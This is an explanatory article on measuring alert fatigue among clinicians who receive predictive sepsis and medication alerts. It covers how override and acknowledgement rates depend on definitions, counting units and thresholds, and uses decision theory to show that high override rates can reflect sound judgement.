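# Measuring alert fatigue in clinicians who receive predictive alerts

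## Predictive alerts and the meaning of alert fatigue

Alert fatigue usually means that clinicians receive so many computer warnings, or so many useless ones, that they stop giving each one the attention it may deserve. Most research on it concerns medication alerts, which appear when a doctor orders a drug and the software finds an interaction, an allergy or a doubtful dose. Many hospitals now also run statistical models on their electronic health records. These models issue a predictive alert when they estimate that a patient is at high risk of a condition such as sepsis, or of general deterioration.

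Clinicians decline or ignore many warnings of both kinds. A nurse may close a sepsis alert out of habit at the end of a long shift, or after examining the patient and finding a better explanation for the fast pulse. Both clicks look the same in the computer's log. Much of the work of measuring alert fatigue is distinguishing these two cases.

### One alert, from score to answer

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Antibiotics and fluids work better the earlier they start, but early sepsis looks different from one patient to the next, so hospitals have turned to prediction. One example is COMPOSER, a neural network deployed in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole process, from risk score to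 clinician response. Every hour, the software collects each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications, and the network uses them to score the patient's risk of developing sepsis within four hours. If a patient's data differ too much from the training data, the output is "indeterminate".

An alert fires when a patient's score exceeds a threshold that someone has to choose. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but also flags more patients who do not have it. The San Diego team set theirs to catch 80 percent of cases. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version in which a score above 0.75 triggers the alert directly. A score between 0.50 and 0.75 triggers it only if a language model also ranks severe sepsis among its top five diagnoses and identifies reasons to suspect a bacterial infection.

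Alert thresholds do not transfer well between hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a product of the records company Epic Systems that 731 hospitals were using in August 2025. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases was 14 at one of the four health systems in the study and 37 at another.

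Before COMPOSER went live, a group of physicians reviewed its output in a trial that kept the alerts off the nurses' screens. Alerts that a system computes and records but does not show to staff are called silent alerts. After the launch, when a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score was over the threshold, the system displayed a message with the main reasons for the score. The nurse could choose "no infection suspected", "sepsis treatment/workup in progress" or "will notify MD immediately".

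A nurse who chooses to notify the physician accepts the alert. Choosing "No infection suspected" is an override, a recorded response that declines the alert's recommendation, in this case with a reason. "Treatment in progress" is not clearly an acceptance or an override, because the nurse agrees about the danger and declines only the prompt. All three responses are also acknowledgements, which record that someone saw the alert but not that anyone then acted on it. If a nurse leaves the chart without choosing, no answer is recorded, and this is a non-response. About 5.9 percent of the alerts ended that way, while over half ended with a promise to notify the physician. If an alert has a close button, closing it without giving a reason is a dismissal.

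If the nurse answered "No infection suspected", the alert stayed silent for that patient for 8 hours, and after either of the other two answers it stayed silent for 12.

Hospitals also choose how alerts appear and who receives them, and both choices affect these numbers. Clinicians must answer an interruptive alert before they can continue working, but they can leave a passive one, such as an icon beside a patient's name, unread. *Alert to Action* reports that the sepsis tool at Ochsner, a health system, sorts patients into four risk bands and produces interruptive alerts only for the top two. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak et al., 2020) explains that Duke University Hospital sends its sepsis alerts to a rapid response team because experience with an earlier tool had suggested that frontline staff, already tired of alerts,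 might be the wrong people to receive more. A response rate therefore depends on the model, the threshold, the way the alert is displayed and the recipient, and hospitals that use the same model may differ in the other three.

### Why most sepsis alerts are false

An alert is true if the patient has sepsis or soon develops it, and false otherwise. The share of alerts that are true is the positive predictive value (PPV). PPV is low for sepsis alerts even with a fairly good model, because few patients have sepsis.

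*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area during a period when the Epic model was running silently. For every 1,000 stays, about 33 involved sepsis. The model flagged 62 percent of these, giving about 20 true alerts, and 12.4 percent of the other 967, giving about 120 false ones. The PPV was therefore about 14 percent, with six false alerts for every true one. If 200 of the 1,000 stays had involved sepsis and the model's error rates had stayed the same, there would have been 124 true alerts and 99 false ones, for a PPV of 56 percent.

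That calculation counts each stay once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues checked each stay hour by hour for sepsis within eight hours of a high score, the PPV fell to 4 percent, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues saw a similar drop. Between 13 and 26 percent of the stays their model flagged involved sepsis, but only 2 to 5 percent of individual high scores came within 4 or 12 hours of its onset. The time window matters as much as the unit counted. For the first version of the Epic model, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,253 of 7,183 emergency visits with an alert involved sepsis (31 percent), but the PPV within six hours was 7.6 percent.

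Hospitals can mute repeat alerts, as San Diego does, but muting can weaken the model's ability to separate patients at high and low risk. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, that ability fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They think this is probably because an early false alert silences the later one that would have fired as sepsis approached.

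Whether an alert counts as true or false also depends on the reference standard, the rule or review a study uses to decide afterwards who had the condition. These studies all use some form of Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires suspected infection and failing organs. In practice, "suspected infection" means that a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues point out that patients with sepsis who never received this treatment do not count as cases. A clinician who wrongly overrides a true alert and orders nothing can therefore cause it to be counted as false.

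### A state, a behaviour or a decline

Researchers widely use the term "alert fatigue" but agree less on its meaning. Van der Sijs, quoted in *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information*, defines it as a mental state that results from "alerts consuming too much time and mental energy" and that can lead a clinician to override relevant alerts along with irrelevant ones. Under this definition, an override is at most a symptom of alert fatigue. *On the alert*, a report on a European workshop, also uses the word "symptom".

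Other definitions are based on behavior. Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), describe alert fatigue as "alert dismissals due to excessive or irrelevant alerts". Légat and colleagues, in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (2018), quote a definition in which a physician becomes less responsive to one type of alert as they see it repeatedly.

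Who counts as fatigued depends on whether alert fatigue is defined as a mental state or a behaviour. A doctor who reads every alert carefully but is exhausted by them has alert fatigue only if it is a mental state. A doctor who has clicked through every sepsis alert since the first day at work shows the behaviour, but without any decline in attention to alerts.

Such mismatches occur in practice. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, who described alerts that went unnoticed, alerts they recognised and cleared by mental shortcut, and alerts that took effort to interpret. The doctors consistently found the last kind fatiguing. Many who cleared familiar alerts at a glance did not feel fatigued, though they risked misreading one. A researcher who used fast dismissals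 to measure fatigue would have recorded it mostly where the doctors did not feel it.

The behavioural definition is also difficult to apply because the words "due to" make fatigue a claim about why a clinician dismissed an alert. A log can show the dismissal, but the reason is usually missing or comes from a short menu.

### Overload and desensitisation

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes the two main accounts of how alerts produce fatigue. The first is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive too much information and have too little time or attention to pick out what is relevant. The second is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert the more often they are exposed to it.

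Overload and desensitisation can occur together, but they call for different remedies. A hospital would address overload by removing uninformative alerts or lightening the work around them. It would address desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing their appearance so that they seem new again. These remedies can conflict, because an alert that keeps changing its appearance takes more effort to read, and overloaded staff have little effort to spare.

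Ancker and colleagues looked for evidence of overload and desensitisation in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received both medication alerts and reminders about recommended care such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30 percent. It fell by a further 10 percent for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits made no difference, and newly launched reminders did not show the decline expected from desensitisation. These results favour overload, but the finding on repeated reminders is harder to interpret. They treated repeats as a sign of overload because repeats seldom contain anything new, but a repeat is also another exposure, so it is hard to separate the two explanations there.

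Neither account applies straightforwardly to sepsis alerts. A San Diego nurse received an average of 1.65 COMPOSER alerts a month, which is hardly enough to overload anyone by itself, although doctors in Newton and colleagues' study felt that on-screen alerts added to the demands of pagers, phone calls, messages and people stopping them in the corridor. Ray and colleagues mention distrust as a third possible driver. With six false alerts for every true one, distrust seems at least as plausible for sepsis as the other two, and the obvious remedy is a more accurate model.

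### Counting without a definition

Ray and colleagues wanted to know how researchers decide that alert fatigue is present. They expected to find the answer in systematic reviews, which have to state their criteria, and they gathered 22 reviews of alerts aimed at clinicians. One of the 22 gave an operational definition, meaning an explicit rule for saying whether fatigue was there. That review, by Kane-Gill and colleagues in 2017, used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ray and colleagues then listed whatever the reviews did report about alerts and responses. The commonest entries, with two rarer ones that bear directly on fatigue, were these:

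| Metric | Reviews reporting it (of 22) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alert quantity | 12 | 54.5% |
| Override rate | 10 | 45.5% |
| Acceptance rate | 10 | 45.5% |
| PPV or appropriateness of the alert | 7 | 31.8% |
| Appropriateness of overrides | 3 | 13.6% |
| Response time | 2 | 9.1% |

An override is appropriate if reviewers using stated criteria judge it clinically justified. Of the measures in the table, the appropriateness of overrides comes closest to distinguishing a tired response from a sound one, but only three reviews reported it. Kane-Gill and colleagues had recommended that future studies measure inappropriate overrides and, separately, mental load or desensitisation.

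The percentages are rough because Ray and colleagues credited a review with a metric even if the reviewers had only planned to collect it, and did not check how far the reviews drew on the same studies. The general finding does not depend on exact percentages. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports much the same finding from 44 individual studies of drug-interaction alerts, which had no consistent measure of fatigue. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, but this measure still needs testing.

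A hospital that treats override rates as a direct measure of alert fatigue may fix the wrong problem. Ray and colleagues give an example from a study of medication alerts in which override rates varied considerably by alert type. Drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. General fatigue should have produced similar override rates for every type. The differences suggest that clinicians were underestimating the danger of interactions in particular, perhaps because the alerts conveyed severity poorly. A hospital that blamed fatigue would reduce the number of interaction alerts and might lose some important ones, when explaining the danger more clearly would have helped more.

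The same mistake is easy to make with sepsis. A clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), complained that the sepsis flag wasn't useful: "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." In the emergency departments that Ostermayer and colleagues studied, the median warning time was zero minutes. Raising the alert threshold there would reduce alerts, and probably overrides, without making the remaining alerts any earlier. If fatigue were measured by the number of alerts, this would look like an improvement.

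### What changes when the alert is a prediction

Most of the evidence on alert fatigue comes from medication alerts, as Ancker and colleagues noted in 2017. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the patient safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, also says that less has been written about other kinds of warning. The doctors Newton and colleagues studied had used only alerts built on fixed rules, as far as the researchers knew.

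The main difference is that a medication alert concerns one order, while a predictive alert concerns an uncertain state of the patient. When a warning appears during prescribing, the doctor can change the order on the screen or leave it alone. *On the alert* therefore defines an override as going ahead without adjusting or cancelling the prescription, and the log can show within seconds whether that happened. A sepsis alert has no order attached. A good response might be an examination, a blood test, a call to a colleague or a second look in an hour, and the person who does it may not be the person who saw the alert.

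Newton and colleagues suggest that alerts based on artificial intelligence might cause the opposite problem, with clinicians accepting them automatically because their PPV is high. The sepsis models described here have far lower PPVs.

Timing also makes predictive alerts harder to judge. When a drug-interaction warning appears, most of the facts are already available, although the danger to a particular patient may be debatable. Sepsis, however, develops over hours, so a nurse who correctly answers "no infection suspected" at noon may be wrong by 6 p.m. Under San Diego's rules, the alert will not fire again for that patient until 8 p.m.

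## Override and acknowledgement rates from alert logs

When a nurse answers an alert with "no infection suspected", the record system adds a line to its alert log. Each line typically records the time, the patient, the type of alert, the user who saw it, the button they pressed and any reason they gave. Hospitals already keep these logs, and a large log can hold millions of alerts, so researchers can start measuring alert fatigue without collecting new data.

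The usual statistic is the override rate, the number of overrides divided by the number of alerts that fired. Acceptance and acknowledgement rates divide the number of alerts accepted or acknowledged by the same total. Depending on how researchers define overrides and alerts, the same log can produce very different rates.

### Which clicks count

McGreevey, Mallozzi and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Alert Burden in Electronic Health Records*, pooled the experience of four US health systems and found no uniform definition of an override. In the drug-interaction alerts they knew best, a clinician could reject the advice and proceed with the order by clicking "override" (with or without giving a reason), "continue", or the X in the corner. An analyst who counts only the "override" clicks will get a lower rate than one who counts all three.

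Acceptance is also hard to define. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 studies and counted an acceptance only if the prescriber changed the prescription. Some researchers had also counted a click on an "acknowledge" button or a promise to monitor the patient. Clicking "acknowledge" doesn't change the order, and a tired prescriber may do it because it is the quickest way past the window, so an acceptance rate that includes these clicks could rise as clinicians become more fatigued. Hussain and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Slight and colleagues, which found evidence of monitoring in only 36 percent of the cases where the prescriber had promised it.

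### Five firings on one patient

Suppose a sepsis alert fires five times for one patient, and the clinician closes it four times and accepts it the fifth time. The override rate per firing is 80 percent. The override rate per patient is 0 percent if patients are scored by whether they eventually received the recommended action, but 100 percent if they are scored by the clinician's first response.

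McGreevey and colleagues describe two measures that separate these units. Effectiveness is the share of patients with an alert for whom the clinician took the intended action, and efficiency is the share of firings that led to that action. In the example, effectiveness is 100 percent and efficiency is 20 percent. If an alert fires *k* times for each patient and the clinician accepts only the last firing, the override rate per firing is (*k* − 1)/*k*. With ten firings per patient, the rate is 90 percent, which looks like severe fatigue even though the clinician took the intended action for every patient.

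Counting by patient also hides delay. If the model scores patients hourly, a clinician who acts only on the fifth alert may do so four hours after the first. A patient who had sepsis from the start will have lost those four hours, but if the infection took hold only in the fourth hour, all five responses may have been right. Both patients would have the same override rate, whichever unit the researcher used.

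Medication alerts also repeat, usually because of something the prescriber does. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh, almost 80 percent of which were duplicate-drug alerts. A doctor who combined tablets of different strengths to make a 9-milligram dose of warfarin could set off several of these with one decision. Predictive alerts can repeat without anyone ordering anything, and the number of repeats depends largely on how long the patient stays above the threshold and on the hospital's muting rules.

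Muting rules can also distort the log. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) describes a rule-based sepsis alert at Penn State's medical centre in Hershey. Doctors could silence the alert for a time by recording why the patient did not need treatment. If they opened the chart but took no action, they could expect to see the alert again. Of the 80 surveyed trainees who knew the alert, 45 percent did not know how to silence it. That figure is uncertain because only 14 percent of the invited trainees took part, but the effect on the log does not depend on its exact value. Doctors who close an alert without giving a reason generate more alerts, so a rate per firing gives their behaviour extra weight.

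### Several recipients, or none

The Penn State alert appeared to any provider who opened the patient's chart. If one of six clinicians starts treatment and the other five close the alert because they see that a colleague is handling it, the logged override rate is 83 percent, even though nobody made a mistake. Drug alerts have less of this problem because they normally go to the person writing the order.

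A hospital can make one person responsible for responding to alerts. In a case study from Ochsner for HIMSS (2024), a health information society, a dedicated "virtual nurse" works through a list of at-risk patients and assesses their alerts. Units with a virtual nurse completed almost seven times as many sepsis screenings as units without one. This difference is weak evidence of alert fatigue among nurses in the other units, because the virtual nurse had no other work competing with the alerts.

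Missing responses are a further problem with passive alerts, which clinicians may never see, as McGreevey and colleagues point out. For passive alerts, and for any alert whose response is a separate task done later, the researcher must decide how to treat cases with no response.

The measured override rate depends on which responses count as declining an alert and which alerts are included. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a paediatric intensive care unit where each automated sepsis alert was supposed to prompt the bedside nurse to complete a second screen. The first group of patients had 895 alerts, and nurses completed 503 screens. In 40 of those screens, the nurse scored the patient high enough to call a bedside huddle; in the other 463, the score was too low. If a low score counts as declining the alert, nurses declined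 92 percent of the alerts they answered, or 52 percent of all alerts. If the 392 alerts without a completed screen also count as declined, the rate is 96 percent of all alerts.

The 92 percent comes from nurses who went through a scoring procedure and judged that the patient probably did not have sepsis, so habitual clicking does not explain it well. The 392 missing screens could reflect fatigue, but the nurses could equally have been busy with another child or have examined the patient and skipped the form.

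### The range for medication alerts

Published override rates for medication alerts are high but vary widely. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies with rates between 46.2 and 96.2 percent. Some of the variation comes from the setting. In a study by Ahn and colleagues, doctors overrode 94 percent of drug-interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57 percent on general wards.

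The overall override rate also depends on the mix of alerts. In a study by Nanji and colleagues, also in the review, clinicians overrode 29 percent of duplicate-drug alerts but 85 percent of those that suggested a substitute from the approved drug list. Switching on more duplicate-drug alerts of this kind would lower a hospital's overall rate even if doctors behaved the same way. Rates for the same type of alert also differ between hospitals, since doctors in Riyadh overrode 95 percent of duplicate-drug alerts.

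In a more recent meta-analysis of drug-interaction alerts alone, O'Sullivan and colleagues calculated a pooled override rate of 79.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval for the average, 73.0 to 86.7 percent). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent, so the average is a poor benchmark for any single hospital.

Override rates are also insensitive to the most common remedy, which is to reduce the number of alerts. Penn Medicine, one of the health systems in the paper by McGreevey and colleagues, started with 675,613 medication alerts a month, of which users overrode 94.6 percent. After pharmacists reviewed the 20 most frequent alerts, the total fell by 23 percent, or about 155,000 alerts a month. The override rate hardly changed, as expected if users had overridden the removed alerts about as often as the remaining ones. Clinicians had far fewer interruptions, but anyone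 using the override rate to track fatigue would have concluded that the project had failed.

### Clicks compared with charts

These ranges reflect a disagreement among researchers about where to look for the prescriber's response. Hussain and colleagues found that researchers used two methods about equally often. Some counted only the buttons that prescribers clicked in the alert window, while others also searched the patient's chart for a later change that matched the advice, such as a lower dose.

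Three teams measured acceptance both from the alert log alone and from the log plus a search of the chart. Adding the chart search raised the measured acceptance rate from 26 to 41 percent in the study by Woods and colleagues, from 40 to 66 percent in the study by Slight and colleagues, and from 18 to 47 percent in the study by McCoy and colleagues. The override rate in the McCoy study was therefore 82 percent by the log alone and 53 percent with the chart search.

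Each method is biased in a predictable direction. A click count misses the response when a doctor closes a warning about warfarin and reduces the dose ten minutes later. It also favours alerts with convenient buttons, because doctors make more of their corrections inside the alert window. A chart search counts changes that the doctor was going to make anyway as responses to the alert. Hussain and colleagues decided that they could not combine the results in a meta-analysis because the literature was split almost evenly between the methods. Their objection applies to any pooled override rate, including the 79.8 percent, unless the pooled studies measured responses in the same way.

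A trial can deal with the main weakness of the chart search by running the alert silently for a comparison group. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on an alert for primary care patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. It used fixed rules, but like a predictive alert, it concerned the patient's condition and appeared before the doctor had ordered anything. Doctors who saw it had to accept it, defer it or give a reason for overriding it. They overrode 59.6 percent of the 1,243 firings and deferred another 14.6 percent, leaving about a quarter accepted.

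Accepting the alert only put its suggested orders into a basket, and the doctor still had to sign them. Doctors signed 33 percent of the accepted orders to start an ACE inhibitor, a common blood pressure drug, and 12 percent of those to change its dose. Despite the alert's poor acceptance rate, doctors in the alert group placed and signed orders in line with its advice 49.9 percent of the time, compared with 34.6 percent in the group whose alerts ran silently. Some of the alert group's orders were placed outside the alert, and Samal and colleagues infer that it influenced some doctors who had not ordered through it.

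### Thirteen percent at Yale

The Epic Sepsis Model fired more than 140,000 alerts at Yale New Haven Health in the first ten months of 2023, and staff acknowledged 13 percent of them. This may be the best-known acknowledgement rate for a predictive alert. In *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) presents it as much as a sign of alert fatigue and workflow burden as of a failing model.

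Mirugwe cites *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which Edelson, Churpek and colleagues compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at Yale. The paper tested Epic's Deterioration Index, a different product from the Sepsis Model, and reports no acknowledgement rates. The number does appear in AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024), which attributes it to a talk by Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale and a co-author of the Edelson paper. AgileMD sells eCART, the deterioration score that Yale adopted. According to Sepsis Alliance's *AgileMD Sponsored Webinar* page, the company sponsored the event and determined its content. Yale does not seem to have published an analysis of the log that supports the figure.

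Johnson co-leads Yale's eCART programme and was well placed to know the numbers, so the 13 percent may well be accurate. It is still hard to interpret because the recap lacks a definition of an acknowledgement and any information about who received the alerts, whether the alerts interrupted anyone, or how the system handled repeats.

AgileMD compares the 13 percent with a rate of over 90 percent for eCART, but the two figures have different denominators. The 13 percent is a share of alerts fired, while the eCART figure is the share of patients with a raised score for whom a nurse completed a sepsis screen, an assessment of how worried the nurse was, or both. If each patient flagged by the Epic model had set off about eight alerts, and staff had acknowledged exactly one per patient, the rate would have been 13 percent per alert and 100 percent per patient. Nothing published shows whether Yale's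 alerts followed that pattern. Yale also tracks compliance with the eCART workflow, which gives nurses a reason to complete the screen whether or not they find the alert useful.

Other hospitals' figures show the same difficulty:

| Alert | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, Yale | Firings that staff acknowledged | 13% |
| eCART, Yale | Patients with a raised score for whom a nurse completed a screen or assessment | Over 90% |
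| COMPOSER, San Diego | Alerts that nurses answered before leaving them | About 94% |
| Paediatric intensive care sepsis alert | Alerts that led to a completed nurse screen | 56% |

The table does not support ranking these alerts by how well staff tolerate them. Boussina and colleagues counted about 235 COMPOSER alerts a month in two emergency departments, while the Epic model produced about 14,000 a month across Yale's whole system. A San Diego nurse could answer with one click and then received no repeat alert for hours, whereas the paediatric nurses had to complete a scored assessment. The low alert volume may well have helped in San Diego, but so would the one-click response and the gap between repeats, and the rates alone do not separate these effects.

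### Reasons as data

Many systems ask clinicians why they are overriding an alert. Their answers should be the log's best evidence of whether they overrode it deliberately or out of habit, but they are often uninformative.

In Riyadh, doctors overrode 4.2 million alerts in two and a half years, and the system prompted them for a reason each time. Two menu options that gave no real explanation accounted for four-fifths of the overrides. "No overridden reason selected" made up 37.7 percent, and "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override took place, made up 43.4 percent. Doctors typed their own reason in fewer than 0.5 percent of cases. Alsaidan and colleagues read these 13,461 entries and found that 68 percent were meaningless characters such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

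A doctor who types "CCCC" in the text box may still have thought about the drug, so the entry is better evidence of impatience with the form than of carelessness about the patient. Two pharmacists reviewed a sample of 307 overrides from these hospitals and judged about four in five to be appropriate.

Override reasons that look more informative can also mislead. Poly and colleagues found that "will monitor" was among the most common reasons for overriding medication alerts, but O'Sullivan and colleagues concluded that it offers little insight into fatigue. Doctors can choose it because they plan to check the patient's potassium, for example, or only because they have learned that it closes the alert window.

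The kidney disease alert produced more varied answers. Of the 742 overrides, 283 carried the reason "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", 188 "will review chart" and 179 "will discuss with patient". These three reasons, which all postpone the decision, account for 88 percent of the overrides. Postponing was often the only sensible response because the alert fired as the doctor opened the chart, when they might not yet have spoken to the patient. Samal and colleagues take the answers as a sign that doctors had read and understood the recommendation, which is plausible, though a log cannot confirm it. They are more doubtful about the separate "remind me next visit" button. It required no justification, so some doctors may have used it to avoid dealing with the alert.

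Clinicians can have good reason to postpone a sepsis alert, but the log shows the same initial response whether or not they look again later.

The menu of reasons also affects which reasons doctors record. Penn State's menu let doctors record that they suspected a cause other than infection, that the patient had just had surgery, or that they intended to order comfort or hospice care, but not that treatment had already begun. Yet of the 67 trainees who found the sepsis tools unhelpful, 69 percent complained that the alert was redundant because the patient was already on treatment. A doctor in that position had to choose an inaccurate reason or give none. San Diego's menu includes an option for patients already on treatment.

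Free-text comments, when clinicians write them, can show why an alert was overridden. Samal and colleagues collected 98 comments. One doctor wrote "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the recommended type of drug had once caused the patient a dangerous swelling. Others wrote "Does not have CKD", disputing the diagnosis, and "Not PCP", passing responsibility to the patient's regular doctor. Another asked the hospital to "ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (BPA is Epic's term for such an alert). All four count equally in the override rate, although the first three are clinical or practical judgements and the fourth is closer to what people usually mean by alert fatigue.

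### From clicks to thinking

Alert logs can miss whether a clinician found an alert useful and why they overrode it. In the *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians described some alerts as "good to know" even though they often did not change what the clinicians did. A doctor who learns something from such an alert and carries on has still overridden it. Another doctor told Newton and colleagues that there was "no fatigue involved" with the hospital's alerts, because the staff did not rely on them. That doctor might have a very high override rate, but it would reflect indifference to the system more than exhaustion.

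A log can reliably show which alerts clinicians almost always decline, which is a good reason to review those alerts. It is much weaker evidence of why clinicians decline them. If the volume of alerts were wearing doctors down, for instance, one would expect a higher override rate where alerts are more frequent. Inpatient doctors in Riyadh received 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered and overrode 93.6 percent of them, while outpatient doctors received 38 and overrode 97.8 percent. The doctors who received more alerts thus overrode a slightly smaller share, but this does not rule out fatigue, because the two groups treated different patients and saw different alerts.

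## Why a high override rate can reflect sound judgement

Even a careful, well-rested clinician would override most sepsis alerts, because most are false. To tell whether an override rate of 80 or 90 percent is a sign of fatigue, researchers need to know roughly how often a clinician with good judgement would override the same alerts. Decision theory offers a way to estimate this.

### When it is worth acting

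Let *b* be the benefit of acting on a true alert, meaning how much better off a patient with sepsis is with treatment than without it. Let *h* be the harm of acting on a false one, such as side effects from unnecessary antibiotics and the staff time they take up. If the patient has sepsis with probability *p*, acting brings an expected benefit of *pb* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*h*. The benefit is larger when

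*p* > *h*/(*b* + *h*)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1/10, so a clinician should act on any alert where the risk of sepsis is above 10 percent.

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula and points out that the ratio of harm to benefit is usually subjective, so the threshold differs between clinicians and between patients. A person's choices can reveal this ratio. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20 percent. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

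The threshold also depends on the action being considered. Pauker and Kassirer, who developed the model in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived one threshold for testing a patient and another for treating without a test. Walking over to look at a patient takes a few minutes, so even a small risk of sepsis justifies it, while giving antibiotics requires a higher risk. A nurse who goes to the bedside, finds nothing worrying and clicks "no infection suspected" has acted on the alert by checking the patient, though not by starting treatment, but the log records only an override.

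When the clinician has already started the treatment, *b* is zero and the threshold is 100 percent, so no alert is worth acting on, however likely the patient is to have sepsis.

### What the clinician already knows

The probability in the formula is the clinician's own estimate, based on everything they know about the patient, so it can be far from the model's score. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, tested software that raised an alert when a patient's orders were unusual compared with the care of similar past patients. One alert recommended continuing heparin, which prevents blood clots, two days after heart surgery. The patient was on the way back to the operating theatre with persistent bleeding, which heparin would have made worse. This was recorded only in the progress notes, which the software did not use.

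With sepsis, the clinician often knows about the danger before the model does. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked at 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where the Epic Sepsis Model had scored every patient. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them. In 84.8 percent of those, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model's performance depended heavily on whether the researchers counted scores from after that point:

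| Scores counted | PPV | Sepsis stays flagged | Ability to separate patients (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 16% | 79% | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 8% | 38% | 0.62 |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 5% | 20% | 0.47 |

The model eventually flagged 79 percent of the stays with sepsis, but only 20 percent before clinicians had begun to test or treat. For about three-quarters of the sepsis patients it flagged, the first alert would have come after someone had started to respond or after the patient met the criteria. Clinicians could reasonably override many of those alerts even though they were correct.

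These figures probably overstate how often the clinicians had recognised sepsis. A lactate test was the first order in 47 percent of the stays with sepsis, and doctors order that test for other reasons too. An alert that arrives after a lactate test but before antibiotics could still speed up treatment.

### Two clinicians with the same override rate

Suppose a model fires 100 alerts, 12 of them true, and the threshold is 10 percent. Information at the bedside would separate 80 patients with a 2.5 percent risk of sepsis, who account for 2 of the true alerts, from 20 with a 50 percent risk, who account for the other 10.

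One clinician reads each alert, checks the patient, overrides the 80 low-risk alerts and answers the 20 high-risk ones. Another overrides 80 alerts at random without looking and answers the remaining 20. The second clinician's figures are averages:

| | Reads the alerts | Overrides at random |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 80% | 80% |
| True alerts answered, of 12 | 10 | 2.4 |
| False alerts answered, of 88 | 10 | 17.6 |
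| Share of overrides made on false alerts | 97.5% | 88% |
| Benefit minus harm (with *b* = 9*h*) | 80*h* | 4*h* |

Both clinicians have the same override rate, but the first does twenty times as much good as the second. Answering all 100 alerts would have produced a net benefit of 20*h*, so the first clinician did better by overriding 80 of them, while the second did worse.

The share of overrides that fell on false alerts is a poor way to distinguish the two clinicians. It is 97.5 percent for the first and still 88 percent for the second, because most of the alerts were false. Even a clinician who overrode all 12 true alerts would have made 68 of the 80 overrides on false ones, or 85 percent. The share can therefore only vary between 85 and 100 percent, however good or bad the clinician's judgement is. The measure works better when true alerts are common. If half the alerts were true, random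 overriding would bring the share down to 50 percent.

The two clinicians differ much more in their responses to true alerts than to false ones. The first answered 83 percent of the true alerts and 11 percent of the false ones, while the second answered 20 percent of each. Discrimination (d′) measures the gap between a clinician's response rates to true and false alerts.

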